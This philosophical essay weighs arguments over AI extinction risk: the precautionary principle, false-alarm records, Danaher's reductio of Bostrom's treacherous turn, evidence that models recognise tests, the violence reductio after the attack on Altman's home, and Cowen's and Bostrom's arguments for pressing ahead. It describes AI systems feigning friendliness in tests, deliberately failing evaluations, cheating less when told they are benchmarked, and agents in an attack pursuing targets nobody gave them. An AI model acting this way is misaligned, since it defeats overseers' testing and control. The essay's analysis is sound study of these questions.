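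The philosopher Price (2023) argues in *Big Bang, Low Bar* that the more disastrous a failure would be, the more improbable it has to be before people can safely ignore it. Price, who signed the 2023 letter, compares AI with the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded in 1986, killing its crew of seven, after managers overruled engineers who had warned that cold weather might make its rubber seals fail. NASA's management had aimed for no more than one catastrophic failure in 100,000 launches, while its engineers put the actual risk at about one in 100. Price suggests that a technology that might kill everyone should meet a standard at least as strict as that of commercial aviation, which has about one serious accident in ten million flights. Critics who dismiss the danger would need to be extraordinarily confident to meet that standard, and Price doubts that they have allowed for the chance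 that they are wrong.

Price's rule is persuasive about which risks to take seriously, but taking a risk seriously doesn't always mean prohibiting the technology. The same low bar would also apply to warnings about the prohibition, such as Amodei's that authoritarian states might build the technology first. If a dictatorship with superintelligence could rule permanently, its rule would also be an existential catastrophe, and Sunstein's objection would apply even to the narrow principle. An advocate of prohibition would then have to show that it carries the smaller risk, for instance because it would bind every country.

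Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025), in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, make a legal case from weaker premises. They argue that precaution is a general principle of international law and that, together with the right to life, it obliges states to act against the risk of extinction from AI, even though scientists disagree about whether the threat exists. They cite a 2022 survey in which over a third of AI researchers thought that AI could cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war. The survey helps show that the threat is realistic in Gardiner's sense, but it doesn't show that a failure would be final. Druzin and colleagues also argue only for a duty to regulate AI, which is much weaker than a duty to prohibit superintelligence.

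An advocate who wants to apply the narrow principle to superintelligence therefore needs evidence that a system could become able to overpower people permanently, rather than merely cost them a lot of money, and that developers could not learn enough from smaller failures beforehand. The attack on Hugging Face in the summer of 2026 is relevant to both points. The agents pursued targets nobody had given them, as people who fear loss of control had predicted. The attack was also a small failure that developers could study, which is how trial and error is supposed to work. Whether its lessons will carry over to much more capable systems is an open engineering question, and we cannot answer it from the history of electricity.

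### The argument from false alarms

Even if the narrow principle is sound, AI may not be dangerous enough for it to apply. The second argument is about that danger. In a 2023 essay, the investor Marc Andreessen traced the fear that human inventions will destroy their makers back to the myth of Prometheus, who stole fire from the gods. He wrote that fire can burn down cities, but that it also kept people warm and safe and became a foundation of civilisation. He argued that the myth leaves out the far greater benefits of new technologies and stirs up emotion instead of analysis.

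Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, gave a longer list that year in the Munk Debate, a public debate on whether AI is an existential threat. He said that Socrates thought writing would ruin people's memories, the Catholic Church feared the printing press, and some people believed passengers could not breathe on a train going 50 kilometres an hour. Yoshua Bengio, another pioneer of AI, objected that AI is different because it could design improved copies of itself. LeCun answered that people had said the same about computers fifty years earlier.

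The argument behind such lists seems to be this:

- People usually overestimate the dangers of new technologies.
- AI is a new technology.
- So people are probably overestimating the dangers of AI.

This argument is inductive, so it could be good without being valid. Its strength depends on whether past alarms were usually false, and a handful of stories is little evidence of that. The blogger Scott Alexander made this complaint about an online thread that described how people once feared coffee and suggested that the fear of AI was equally foolish. He compared this to concluding that AI is a kind of fish because someone wrongly denied that halibut are fish. Everyone already knew that some alarms are false. People have also ignored some dangers for too long, and Alexander mentions tobacco and lead in petrol. To support the conclusion about AI, somebody would have to show that false alarms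 are more common than ignored dangers, and as far as Alexander knows nobody has.

Alexander found the same fault on the other side. Russell likes to recall that the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed the idea of getting energy from atoms less than a day before Leo Szilard worked out how a nuclear chain reaction could do it. Russell uses the story to warn against certainty that superintelligence is impossible. The story shows that a great scientist can be wrong about what is possible, but so do many other stories, and experts have also been right to call some things impossible, such as perpetual motion machines.

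One problem with these examples is that the people who offer them chose them. Suppose there have been hundreds of alarms, and that either 90% or 50% of them were false (these numbers are invented too). Someone looking for ten false alarms would find them in either case, so the list is no evidence about which percentage is right. If ten alarms drawn at random all proved false, that would be strong evidence for 90%. It would happen about 35% of the time if 90% of alarms were false and about 0.1% of the time if 50% were, a ratio of more than 350 to 1.

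The nearest thing to a count is Hansen and Tickner's chapter for the European Environment Agency, *The precautionary principle and false alarms*. They searched the literature for cases in which critics said governments had regulated a danger that did not exist. They found 88 and confirmed only four as false alarms: a mass vaccination in the United States against a swine flu epidemic that never came, warning labels on the sweetener saccharin, restrictions on irradiating food, and extra planting of corn against a blight that did not return. In about a third of the 88 cases the danger was real, and in another third the evidence was still unsettled.

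These figures undermine the claim that precaution constantly goes wrong, but they don't show that most alarms are true. Hansen and Tickner counted a case as a false alarm only if a government had acted on it and scientists had later become highly confident that there was no danger. They left out alarms that no government acted on, however unfounded, including the supposed link between coffee and pancreatic cancer. Somebody had already called each of the 88 cases a false alarm, so they weren't a random sample of all warnings. Two of the four confirmed cases, the flu and the blight, were natural threats, so they provide little evidence about fear of technology.

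### Survivorship bias and reference classes

LeCun's examples of writing, printing, trains and computers are all old technologies that people still use. A list of familiar technologies is almost bound to suffer from survivorship bias, the error of judging only from the cases that survived. Airships once carried passengers across the Atlantic, and people who called them too dangerous for that purpose were right. Hardly anyone cites their warning now, because so few people think about airships.

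With airships at the head of the list, the argument can run the other way:

- Many new technologies have proved unsafe, and nobody managed to make them safe step by step.
- AI is a new technology.
- So AI is probably unsafe, and nobody will manage to make it safe step by step.

This argument is no better than the original, because each takes its first premise from examples chosen for how they turned out. But the airship does give the Bloomberg editors some support, since airships crashed, people noticed, and airlines turned to aeroplanes. Survivorship bias weakens the claim that past alarms were mostly false, but not the claim that societies have been good at dropping technologies that failed in visible and survivable ways.

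Some alarms look false in hindsight only because people acted on them. In the 1970s scientists found that nitrites, which preserve bacon and other cured meats, can form compounds in the body that cause cancer. According to Hansen and Tickner, American regulators responded by limiting nitrites and requiring additives that block the reaction, and within about twenty years the average amount left in cured meat had fallen to a fifth of its former level. Some authors nevertheless later called the alarm one of the greatest unfounded scares of recent times.

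The bias is complete for extinction. In the example of the 50 inventions, every society that survives to write its history will record 50 successes, whether its chance of surviving was 36% or 99%. So our survival so far is weak evidence that technologies cannot kill everyone. Near misses and smaller catastrophes would be more informative, since people live to record them.

Even with a complete list of past alarms, we would still have to decide which ones to compare with AI. A reference class is a set of past cases used to estimate how likely an outcome is in a new case. AI belongs to many such classes. It is a new technology, and most new technologies have turned out tolerably well. Warnings about AI are also predictions of the end of the world, and every such prediction whose date has passed has been wrong. But superintelligence would also be a rival more capable than people, and many animals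 have fared badly since people became more capable than they are. Some warnings about AI come from people who are building it, just as the warnings about the *Challenger* came from engineers who had designed the part that failed. Each class suggests a different probability, and debaters tend to choose the class that supports their position.

A reference class is useful if its members share whatever produces the outcome. The alarms about writing and radio are reasonable comparisons for the fear that chatbots will make students lazy, since they concern a similar effect on human minds. Looms are a relevant but imperfect comparison for the fear of unemployment. Transformer notes that AI threatens mental work rather than the physical work threatened by earlier machines, and that the professionals at risk today have far more political influence than the Luddites had. Printing presses are a poor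 comparison for the fear of losing control of AI, because they don't pursue aims of their own.

Transformer predicts from this history that the economic backlash against AI will probably fail, but its failure would not show that the critics are wrong. The Doge ignored de Strata, even though printing did threaten the scribes' income.

LeCun, replying to Bengio, tries to find a precedent for the feature that is supposed to make AI different from earlier technologies, its potential to design its own successors. If people said fifty years ago that computers would soon do this, and they didn't, the prediction has a bad record. But a prediction that fails at first can still come true later. The record counts for less once there is direct evidence about the machines themselves, and by 2026 Amodei was reporting that AI had begun to speed up the development of better AI.

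The argument from false alarms still supports a modest presumption against alarm, whose strength depends on how closely AI resembles the earlier cases. Suppose that one in ten past warnings of grave harm from a technology was right (another invented number). Someone who is sure that AI is like those technologies should start from a 10% probability that the warnings about it are right. Someone who thinks there is only an even chance that AI is like them, and who would otherwise put the danger at 30% on the direct evidence, should start from 20%. The record lowers this second person's estimate by ten percentage points, a real reduction but not enough to outweigh strong evidence about how the systems behave.

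The presumption is also less reassuring when the possible harm is worse. If there is a 10% chance that a sweetener causes illness, it may be reasonable to label it, keep testing and withdraw it if people fall sick. A 10% chance of extinction would be a million times the accident rate that Price takes from aviation as an upper limit.

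## Does fear of AI extinction lead to paralysis or violence?

Critics have also used reductios against people who expect AI to cause extinction. One is that their reasoning would stop anyone from ever trusting an AI system, however well it behaved. The other is that they would have to approve of violence against the people who build AI, so their belief must be wrong or insincere.

### The treacherous turn

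The charge about trust comes from John Danaher's *Why AI Doomsayers are like Sceptical Theists and Why it Matters* (2015), which examines one step in Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. Bostrom argues that the first superintelligence might be powerful enough to shape the future of life on Earth, that intelligence does not guarantee benevolence, and that almost any goal would give the system a reason to collect resources, including ones people need to survive. An obvious reply is that developers should test the system before releasing it. They could keep it in a sealed simulation, called a "box" in the literature, and watch how it behaves in many realistic situations.

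Bostrom argues that a hostile system could pass safety tests. If it worked out that its developers would release it only if it seemed friendly, it would have a strong reason to seem friendly and hide its real goals until it was too powerful for anyone to stop. Bostrom calls this the treacherous turn. The system might also deliberately fail the harder tests to avoid alarming anyone. It might even let its developers destroy it if it predicted that they would then build a similar system with similar goals.

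Danaher recognised this move from the philosophy of religion. An old argument against God's existence starts from suffering that seems to serve no purpose, such as that of a deer caught unseen in a forest fire. A perfectly good and all-powerful God would allow such suffering only if some greater good required it. No greater good seems to require it, so probably none does, and such a God probably does not exist. Philosophers known as sceptical theists reject the inference that no greater good probably requires the suffering just because none seems to. They say humans know so little about what goods there are, and how they depend on one another, that God may have reasons we cannot grasp.

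Sceptical theists deny that we have good evidence that suffering is pointless just because it seems pointless to us. Bostrom similarly denies that we have good evidence that an AI is friendly just because its behaviour seems friendly. Both appeal to the gap between human understanding and a far greater intelligence.

Opponents of sceptical theism argue that it leads to moral paralysis. Suppose you find a child in the woods, tied to a tree and bleeding to death. Almost anyone would untie the child and call an ambulance. But people who think that terrible suffering may serve a good beyond their understanding seem to have no idea whether they should help. The opponents want sceptical theists to give up the principle that leads to paralysis, not to accept the paralysis.

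### Danaher's reductio and its rival

Danaher thinks that the treacherous turn may lead to a similar paralysis, though one limited to our dealings with AI. If a system can hide its intelligence, then one may already be doing so. Danaher's examples were Google's self-driving car and IBM's Watson, a program that had won a television quiz show. Perhaps they were only biding their time until people let them onto the roads and into the hospitals. The reductio, slightly shortened, is:

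- If an idea commits us to absurd beliefs, we ought to abandon or revise it.
- The treacherous turn commits us to absurd beliefs.
- So we ought to abandon or revise the treacherous turn.

The second premise is the one that needs defending, and Danaher offers two defences. First, engineers constantly judge AI systems by how they have behaved so far, this has worked reasonably well, and it seems absurd to stop. Second, the treacherous turn resembles David Hume's argument that nobody can infer from past sunrises that the sun will rise tomorrow. Hume may have been right about the logic, but people sensibly ignore the point in everyday life. Danaher concludes only that developers should keep testing cautiously and give outlandish scenarios less weight, not that AI is safe.

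Danaher then offers a rival argument. Our sense of what is outlandish comes from a world without superintelligence, so it may be a poor guide to what a superintelligence would do. If Bostrom is right to take such scenarios seriously, we should be far more worried than he is, shut down all AI research, and hope that no existing system has already made the treacherous turn. The benefits of AI would not reassure us, because a system might help people for years as part of a plan that ended badly for them.

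Danaher gives a reason to prefer this reading. If God made everything, then everything we see is some evidence of God's intentions, so it is odd for a theist to be so sceptical about them. A superintelligence would not have made the world, and people testing it in a box would have very little evidence of its intentions. Danaher declines to choose between the two arguments, which resemble the vegetarian's and the butcher's. Both start from the claim that if the treacherous turn is a serious possibility, we should distrust every AI system, but one concludes that we should distrust them all and the other that the treacherous turn is not a serious possibility.

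That shared claim is open to doubt because it depends on reading Bostrom as saying that no amount of testing could ever show that a system was safe. Danaher gives reasons for this reading, such as how often the treacherous turn comes up in the book, but concedes that some level of evidence might have satisfied Bostrom. A narrower principle would be that good behaviour is weak evidence of safety if the system can recognise a test and has a motive to pass it. Similarly, a restaurant inspector who telephones a week ahead learns little from a clean kitchen. People don't conclude from this that every kitchen is filthy or that inspections are pointless, because the inspector can come unannounced.

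A calculation with invented numbers shows how much the narrower principle leaves intact. Suppose developers think there is a 10% chance that a new system is hostile. A safe system passes every test, while a hostile one passes the tests it recognises and reveals its hostility on the rest.

| Share of tests a hostile system recognises | Chance it is hostile after 20 passes | After 100 passes |
|---|---|---|
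| 50% | about 1 in 10 million | practically zero |
| 95% | about 4% | less than 0.1% |
| 100% | 10% | 10% |

Bostrom is right that developers learn nothing from testing in the bottom row, but a pass doesn't make them more suspicious either. The 10% needs another basis, such as Bostrom's arguments about goals or an examination of the system's inner workings. The treacherous turn removes one source of reassurance, but it gives nobody grounds to fear a self-driving car without some independent reason for suspicion. This also answers the comparison with Hume, whose doubt applies equally to every prediction. We know of nothing that would stop the sun from rising tomorrow, whereas a test differs from real use in ways that a capable system might notice.

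### How the judgement of absurdity has aged

In 2015, a system that noticed such differences was a thought experiment. By late 2026, developers and the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) were reporting models that often suspect they are being tested (AISI, *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, 2026). Apollo Research (2026), which evaluates AI systems, warns that a model capable of deception might try to look harmless during a test and behave differently afterwards. Danaher's reductio treats this possibility as absurd.

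These reports seriously weaken the first defence of Danaher's second premise. Judging a machine by its record worked well partly because machines could not tell a test from ordinary use. Once they can, a good test result may not carry over to ordinary use.

The reports do not show that any model is hiding a long-term plan, and a model that suspects it is being tested does not necessarily act differently. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared how six models behaved in safety tests at OpenAI and in real use. All six did worse in the tests, the opposite of what one would expect if they were faking good behavior. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference to its behavior, but telling it what the test was for made a large difference.

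There is also some evidence on the other side. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a quick, tentative experiment in which Anthropic's Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of its attempts at one task, but in only 7% when an added line told it that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The previous version's cheating rate hardly changed when the line was added. A treacherous turn involves behaving better under observation, but it also requires a hostile goal and the patience to pursue it over a long time. Cheating on a task is poor evidence of either the goal or the patience.

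So the second premise now looks false if "absurd beliefs" means doubts about whether a model's test results will hold up in use, but it still looks true if the phrase means the belief that any AI system, however simple, may be plotting against us. Researchers learned about test awareness by studying the models, including what the models wrote while working, so examining these systems can evidently still reveal unwelcome facts.

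### "If you believed that, you would be violent"

The second reductio spread in April 2026, after an attack on Sam Altman's home in San Francisco. Platformer's *Sam Altman’s second thoughts* reports that the criminal complaint alleges a young man attacked the house early one Friday, then went to OpenAI's headquarters and threatened to kill everyone inside. People who expect AI to cause extinction condemned the attack, and some of their opponents replied that the condemnation made no sense. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz collected examples in *Political Violence Is Never Acceptable*. One person told those condemning the attack to "have the courage of your convictions" or shut up. Another found it incoherent to say that someone will cause human extinction but that nobody may use force to prevent it.

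As a reductio, the argument runs:

- Anyone who believes that AI will probably kill everyone must approve of violence against the people building it.
- Such violence is wrong.
- So it is false that AI will probably kill everyone.

Even if both premises were true, the conclusion would not follow. The forecast is a claim of fact, and a reduction to the undesirable shows only that accepting it would have bad consequences, not that it is false. Yudkowsky mocks the inference by imagining laws of physics that allow a disaster only if nobody could use it to argue for violence.

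Other critics used the first premise to argue that believers in the forecast must not really believe it, because they do not approve of violence. This version is valid, but it concerns the believers' sincerity, not whether the forecast is true. Mowshowitz describes the two versions together as a trap in which anyone who supports violence is a menace and anyone who condemns it is a fraud whom the public can ignore.

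Both versions need the first premise, which hides at least three assumptions:

- If the stakes are high enough, they override every moral limit.
- Violence would make extinction less likely.
- Private individuals may use it outside the law.

A believer has to approve of violence only if all three are true, so rejecting any one of them is enough to escape.

Mowshowitz rejects the assumption about moral limits, writing that violence would be immoral "even if it were effective". Most people would likewise say that a surgeon may not kill one patient to provide organs for five others, although they agree that five deaths are worse than one. Some philosophers hold that such limits no longer apply when enough lives are at stake, and a strict consequentialist, who judges acts only by their results, never accepted them. But a person can accept the forecast about AI without holding either of these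 ethical views, and a consequentialist would still have to ask what violence would achieve.

Yudkowsky mainly argues that violence would not work. If an accident removed a researcher who was about to make the next advance, someone else would make a different one a few months later, and if one company closed, its rivals would buy its chips. Stopping one coal-fired power station makes the world slightly less warm, but shutting down 5% of AI research would not save 5% of humanity, because a superintelligence that arrived a little later would still kill everyone. In his view, only a worldwide agreement could prevent that, and violence makes such an agreement harder to reach by turning the public and politicians against the people who want it. He adds that some AI enthusiasts have been taunting campaigners for not being violent, which they would be unlikely to do if they expected violence to work.

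Yudkowsky compares a violent campaigner to a parent who starts killing puppies because their child has cancer. However sure the parent is of the diagnosis, killing puppies won't cure the child. The comparison makes his case look easier than it is, because the heads of AI companies have much more to do with AI than puppies have to do with cancer. His conclusion depends on the argument that the companies and their staff are replaceable and that violence would do lasting damage to the cause. He also says that nonviolent movements succeed more often, which some of his readers dispute. Still, critics who call believers incoherent have to show that violence would reduce the danger, and in the examples Mowshowitz collected, they mostly assume that it would.

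Some critics answered that anyone who argues that violence would not work is admitting they would support it if it did. Mowshowitz considers this perhaps the worst argument of all. People focus on effectiveness because nearly everyone already agrees that violence is immoral. If someone says that robbing a particular bank would fail, nobody expects them to add that robbery is wrong. The practical and moral arguments against violence have different weaknesses. The practical argument depends on circumstances, which can change. The moral argument avoids this problem, but it is unlikely to persuade someone who has already decided that morality no longer applies, and that is the person Yudkowsky most needs to persuade.

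The assumption about private individuals leaves out the distinction most people easily draw between state force and private violence. Yudkowsky points out that in a well-run country, the state's force is predictable and avoidable because it comes from a few known sources and people who follow the rules can expect to be left alone. Nobody can plan around a stranger who has privately decided that they deserve punishment. A person can therefore want a law against building superintelligence, enforced like other laws, and still be horrified by an attack on someone's home.

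### A test on other beliefs

The first premise also fails when applied to nuclear weapons. In the Cold War, millions of people believed that a nuclear war might well destroy civilisation. By the critics' reasoning, they should have attacked uranium mine owners, to use Yudkowsky's example. Instead, governments and campaigners worked for treaties that slowed the spread of the weapons, and few people now doubt that their fear was sincere.

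Altman is an even more awkward case for this argument. In 2015 he wrote that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity", according to Platformer, and in 2023 he and the heads of Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed the Center for AI Safety's statement on extinction. If taking the danger seriously committed a person to approving of violence against AI developers, Altman would have to approve of violence against himself. A critic could reply that the premise applies only to people who think extinction is likely, not merely possible. But on the critic's own assumptions, a 10% chance of losing everyone should be more than enough to override moral limits, so it is hard to see why the argument would apply only to people with higher estimates.

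The same reasoning applies to the hopes for AI. If AI will cure most diseases, anyone who delays it is responsible for many deaths. According to Mowshowitz, some supporters of faster development have called for violence against AI's opponents for this reason. Most supporters have not, and nobody concludes from this that they secretly doubt AI will cure diseases.

### When states use the force

Yudkowsky's replies leave him open to a different objection, because the law he wants would be backed by force. In a 2023 *Time* article, he called for a worldwide halt to large AI training runs and wrote that governments should "be willing to destroy a rogue data center by airstrike". Critics have cited the line ever since as proof that he calls for violence. Mowshowitz considers this criticism bad faith because it equates asking governments to enforce rules with threatening people.

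A few days after the attack on Altman's home, the podcaster Liron Shapira debated the line with John Alioto, an AI engineer, in *Did Eliezer Yudkowsky Really Call for VIOLENCE?* Shapira, who puts the chance of catastrophe by 2050 at around 50%, argued that every serious law is ultimately backed by force. A guard may shoot an intruder who is trying to blow up a dam, but someone who proposes guarding dams is not calling for violence. If the penalty for breaking the treaty were only a fine, a government that expected to get rich from superintelligence would pay it.

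Alioto answered that an airstrike is violence whether or not it is lawful, because people work in data centres. He added that this did not make Yudkowsky responsible for anybody's crimes, and that Yudkowsky had never called for vigilantes. So both men agreed that enforcing a treaty is different from attacking someone's home. Alioto said he would not have objected if the article had said "sufficient enforcement", although he understood that this might include military action. Shapira at first thought that people who called the article violent were being dishonest, but later decided that they were sincerely reacting to the word "airstrike".

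Yudkowsky has a good reply about the choice of words. A threat is meant to deter, and it can do so only if the other side understands it. He cites the view that Hitler invaded Poland in 1939 partly because he mistook Britain's polite diplomatic warnings for softness. A government that took the euphemism "sufficient enforcement" to mean sanctions might build the data centre and start a war.

Alioto's stronger point was about countries that never signed. The 2023 article refers to a country "outside the agreement" and makes no exception for allies or for data centres in cities. If France stayed out of the treaty and built a large data centre in Paris, perhaps to stream video games, the article would seem to allow an attack on it. Shapira, who had been defending a treaty that nearly every government had voted for, partly conceded the point. He said that if the United States and China made an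 agreement and then bombed countries that had refused to join, it would not be much of an international treaty.

Yudkowsky's distinction does not by itself justify using force. A clear threat against France would be predictable, and France could avoid the attack by closing the data centre, but the same is true of a protection racket. Yudkowsky grants that a predictable law can be unjust, like one that takes two thirds of a peasant's harvest and gives little in return. Predictability explains why a treaty backed by force differs from an attack on someone's house. To justify the force, its advocates would also have to show that the states behind the treaty had the authority to impose it and that the danger was grave enough.

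Yudkowsky would have the great powers destroy an illegal data centre in North Korea if diplomacy failed, even though North Korea has nuclear weapons, because he thinks the alternative is that everyone dies. He doubts that North Korea would retaliate, but he accepts the risk. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at one in a thousand could reasonably refuse to run that risk. Alioto kept asking Shapira where his 50% estimate came from. Someone who believes the forecast can consistently hold that high stakes justify states in doing things that individuals should never do, as most people believe about war. But the case for state action then depends heavily on the size of the danger, and so on whether the estimate is sound. The claim that a ban would also require a police state is a separate prediction about what governments would do.

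### Can the acts of some believers refute a belief?

The suspect in the Altman case had posted in an online chat run by PauseAI, a group that campaigns for a halt to AI development. Mowshowitz writes that none of the messages explicitly called for violence, and PauseAI condemned the attack. Some commentators thought this connection was enough to discredit the idea that AI might end humanity.

Alioto, who thinks the idea is mistaken, refused to argue this way. He told Shapira that other people's crimes were "not a strike against your beliefs". But earlier in the same conversation, he had said that Ted Kaczynski, the American terrorist known as the Unabomber, forfeited any claim to have had a good idea about anything. Shapira asked what would follow if Kaczynski had proved a mathematical theorem. Kaczynski had been a mathematician, and his theorems remain true. Alioto replied that mathematics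 can be checked and that he had meant opinions. But opinions about AI can also be checked, if less conclusively, by looking at how the systems behave and whether the arguments are sound. Alioto's remark about Kaczynski fairly describes how audiences react to a terrorist, and that reaction gives a movement good reason to want nothing to do with one.

Threats of violence from people who hold a belief also don't show that the belief is false. Some people who think AI will probably kill everyone have threatened violence, and so have some people who deny this. If such threats could refute a belief, both beliefs would be false, which is impossible because one is the denial of the other.

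Believers' actions can still be evidence about whether to trust them, which matters when the public relies on their word instead of checking their reasons. Those actions also bear on how believers ought to speak. Mowshowitz urges people who fear extinction to stop calling developers murderers and saying that the companies brought the attacks on themselves, even if they think it is true. He sees nothing wrong with saying that if anyone builds superintelligence, everyone will die, because that describes a cause and its effect without accusing anybody.

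Others wanted more restraint. Altman asked people to "de-escalate the rhetoric", and one commentator whom Mowshowitz quotes said that promoting the idea of AI ending humanity "has to stop". Frightening forecasts may well make attacks slightly more likely, because any large audience includes a few unstable people. A person could reasonably decide that a far-fetched warning isn't worth that risk. But if the danger is real, keeping quiet could do far more harm, so people need to judge how likely the warning is to be true before deciding whether it should stop.

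## Do arguments for pressing ahead have absurd consequences of their own?

Two well-known arguments for pressing ahead with AI try to make their case without a good estimate of the danger. The economist Tyler Cowen thinks nobody can make such an estimate. Bostrom, whose *Superintelligence* did much to spread alarm about AI, now calculates that for people alive today, even a very large risk could be worth taking. Critics have answered both arguments with reductios.

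### "Nobody can know"

Cowen (2023), in *There Is No Turning Back on AI*, argues that we can no more foresee where AI will lead than the people who saw the first printed books could foresee where printing would. He therefore recommends responding to predictions of extinction with "radical agnosticism", which treats every specific scenario as unlikely. He also distrusts pessimism that people reach by reasoning from a blank slate. Destruction is easier to describe than a future whose parts fit together, so the longer people reason this way, the darker the future looks to them. He concludes that "we should take the plunge".

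Scott Alexander replied in Astral Codex Ten's *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy* that this amounts to saying we have no idea what will happen, so it will be fine. To show that the reasoning proves too much, he imagines astronomers spotting a 100-mile-long starship approaching Earth. We would have no idea what was about to happen, and hardly anyone would find that reassuring.

Alexander considers three ways to strengthen the argument. The first is that no major invention has killed humanity so far. He answers with a different reference class, early human species, in which the more intelligent repeatedly replaced the less intelligent. (The biology here is loose, since a species that evolves into another has not been wiped out by it.) The second treats extinction as one of a hundred possible outcomes, with a chance of about 1%. But the aliens might also be scientists, missionaries or traders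 short of uranium, and listing more possibilities doesn't make their ship any safer. The third puts the chance at zero until somebody proves otherwise. Alexander compares this to doctors saying there was no evidence that the new coronavirus could spread between people, when nobody had yet studied the question.

Alexander's own rule for total uncertainty has problems too. He says that someone who knows nothing about a statement should give it a probability of 50%. But suppose the aliens have come either to trade, to convert us or to kill us. These explanations can't each have a 50% chance, because the total would be 150%. Knowing nothing about a statement therefore doesn't justify any particular probability, high or low. Alexander makes a stronger point when he asks Cowen to argue for a specific estimate, as Alexander has tried to do for his own 33%.

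Alexander's starship example is also weaker against Cowen's essay as a whole than against the inference Alexander took from it. Cowen supports research on making AI safe and has funded some of it. He considers the objection that nobody would board a plane without knowing whether it could land, and answers that staying on the ground is not an option. In his view, American dominance and slow technological change made recent decades unusually calm, and that calm is ending anyway. People will face radical uncertainty whatever they do, so he thinks they may as well get the benefits of AI.

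This is a better argument, but it relies on predictions. Cowen expects AI to do considerably more good than harm, expects waiting to help China, and sees no prospect of international cooperation. A consistent agnostic would have to doubt these forecasts too. Cowen could reply that they concern the near future, which he thinks people can predict, if imperfectly. But many warnings about AI also concern the next few years. A commenter on *Response to Tyler Cowen's Existential risk, AI* points out that engineers don't need to know what nuclear power will do to civilisation to tell in advance that a certain reactor design might melt down.

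### Uncertainty as a reason against drastic policy

Cowen's defenders can argue more plausibly that uncertainty is a reason to avoid drastic policies, not a reason to be unconcerned. Someone who has no idea what the starship will do has good reason to watch it closely, prepare the hospitals, and avoid firing missiles at it.

Narayanan and Kapoor give the most developed version of this defence in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*. A forecaster can justify a probability to a sceptic by pointing to similar past cases or by deducing it from a reliable theory. Both methods help with asteroids, because astronomers have recorded thousands of small impacts and can use physics to work out how often large ones should occur. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that neither works for extinction by AI, so the probability rests only on the forecaster's judgement.

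Those judgements vary widely. In a forecasting tournament in late 2022, the median AI expert put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%. A quarter of the experts said 12% or more, and a quarter said 0.25% or less. Among forecasting specialists, the median was 0.38%. Track records can't settle who is right, because errors about very rare events barely affect them. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine a forecaster who is perfect except for never giving a probability below 1%. Under one standard scoring method, it would take on the order of a hundred million forecasts to detect the fault.

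They conclude that governments should not impose costly restrictions based on such numbers, because in a liberal democracy a disputed belief, which a sensible citizen may decline to share, is not a good enough reason to restrict anyone. In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they recommend reducing the uncertainty and building resilience, so that society can withstand many kinds of failure. A later essay from the institute, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, adds that trying to keep dangerous AI out of the wrong hands is brittle because it depends on a single chokepoint. It also warns that governments that neglect resilience may end up needing extraordinary measures.

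Estimates can vary widely without being low, however. The median expert's estimate and the median forecasting specialist's differ by a factor of eight, but their average is still 1.7%, which is a high probability for human extinction. The effects of restrictions are also uncertain. On AI Snake Oil, the blog where Narayanan and Kapoor's essay appeared, the reader Aryeh Englander asked how they could doubt every forecast and still say that restrictive policies "are likely to increase x-risk". Englander thinks the uncertainty supports neither restricting AI nor leaving it alone.

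It is also hard to say which policy is the drastic one. People are building AI, whereas the starship is coming whatever we do, so a company that trains a system it does not understand is changing the status quo. Narayanan and Kapoor have a strong case against governments restricting people on the basis of a guess, but a weaker one against asking developers to show that the guess is wrong, at least if it would be too late to build resilience after the first failure.

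### Surgery for a fatal condition

Bostrom's argument can hold under much of this uncertainty, because it requires only that the risk be below a very high threshold. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom 2026) compares building superintelligence to risky heart surgery on a patient who will otherwise die soon. Bostrom rejects the comparison with Russian roulette because a person who declines to play is safe, whereas about 170,000 people already die every day. A 2026 post on Cowen's blog Marginal Revolution, also titled *Optimal timing for superintelligence*, reproduced the abstract without comment.

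Bostrom counts only the interests of people alive today. This is a form of the person-affecting view, on which an outcome is better or worse only for people who exist or will exist anyway. If a couple decides not to have a child, they have not made things worse for a child who never exists. Extinction is still terrible on this view, since it would kill some eight billion people, but the absence of later generations adds nothing to the loss. On an impersonal view, those generations count too, and may outweigh everything else because there could be so many of them. Bostrom leaves that view for future work.

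His simplest model compares launching superintelligence now with never launching it. Suppose people alive today would live L0 more years on average without it, and L1 more years if it goes well. Let p be the chance that it kills everyone at once.

- Refusing gives an average of L0 years.
- Launching gives an average of (1 − p) × L1 years, because a catastrophe gives none.
- So launching gives more years if (1 − p) × L1 > L0, which means p < 1 − L0/L1.

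Bostrom sets L0, the average remaining years of life without launching, at 40, which is roughly the world's life expectancy at birth (73) minus its median age (a little over 30). For L1, the average if the launch goes well, he assumes that medicine could keep everyone's risk of dying at the level of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07% a year. At that rate people would live another 1/0.0007 years on average, or about 1,400. Launching therefore raises life expectancy if the chance of avoiding catastrophe is above 40/1,400, or just under 3%, so the chance of catastrophe can be as high as about 97%. Even with a 90% chance of killing everyone, the average would be 140 years, more than three times the 40 expected without launching.

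The threshold is sensitive to L1. If superintelligence gave people only 20 extra years, it would be 1 − 40/60, or about 33%.

### Two readings of the 97%

The arithmetic is correct, and Bostrom accepts its conclusion that high risks are often worth taking. The mathematician Olle Haggstrom instead treats that conclusion as a reason to doubt the premises. In *Full speed ahead!*, he suggests asking ordinary people what risk of dying in an AI apocalypse in 2030 they would accept for the prospect of living to 1,000. He expects them to reject 95%, 20% and even 1%, and to find the question bizarre. If he is right, people care about something the formula leaves out.

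Critics on internet forums found a sharper case in one of Bostrom's footnotes, where p stands for the expected share of humanity that dies. Under that definition, a launch could be certain to kill 96% of people and give the other 4% another 1,400 years. The average would be 56 years, more than people could expect without the launch, yet almost anyone would call it mass murder. Bostrom replied that deliberately killing a random part of humanity may differ morally from letting technology advance, even if the numbers match. He added that the model shows only when launching would raise life expectancy, not when the risk is acceptable. This is a fair answer, but in giving it Bostrom concedes that life expectancy does not settle whether to launch.

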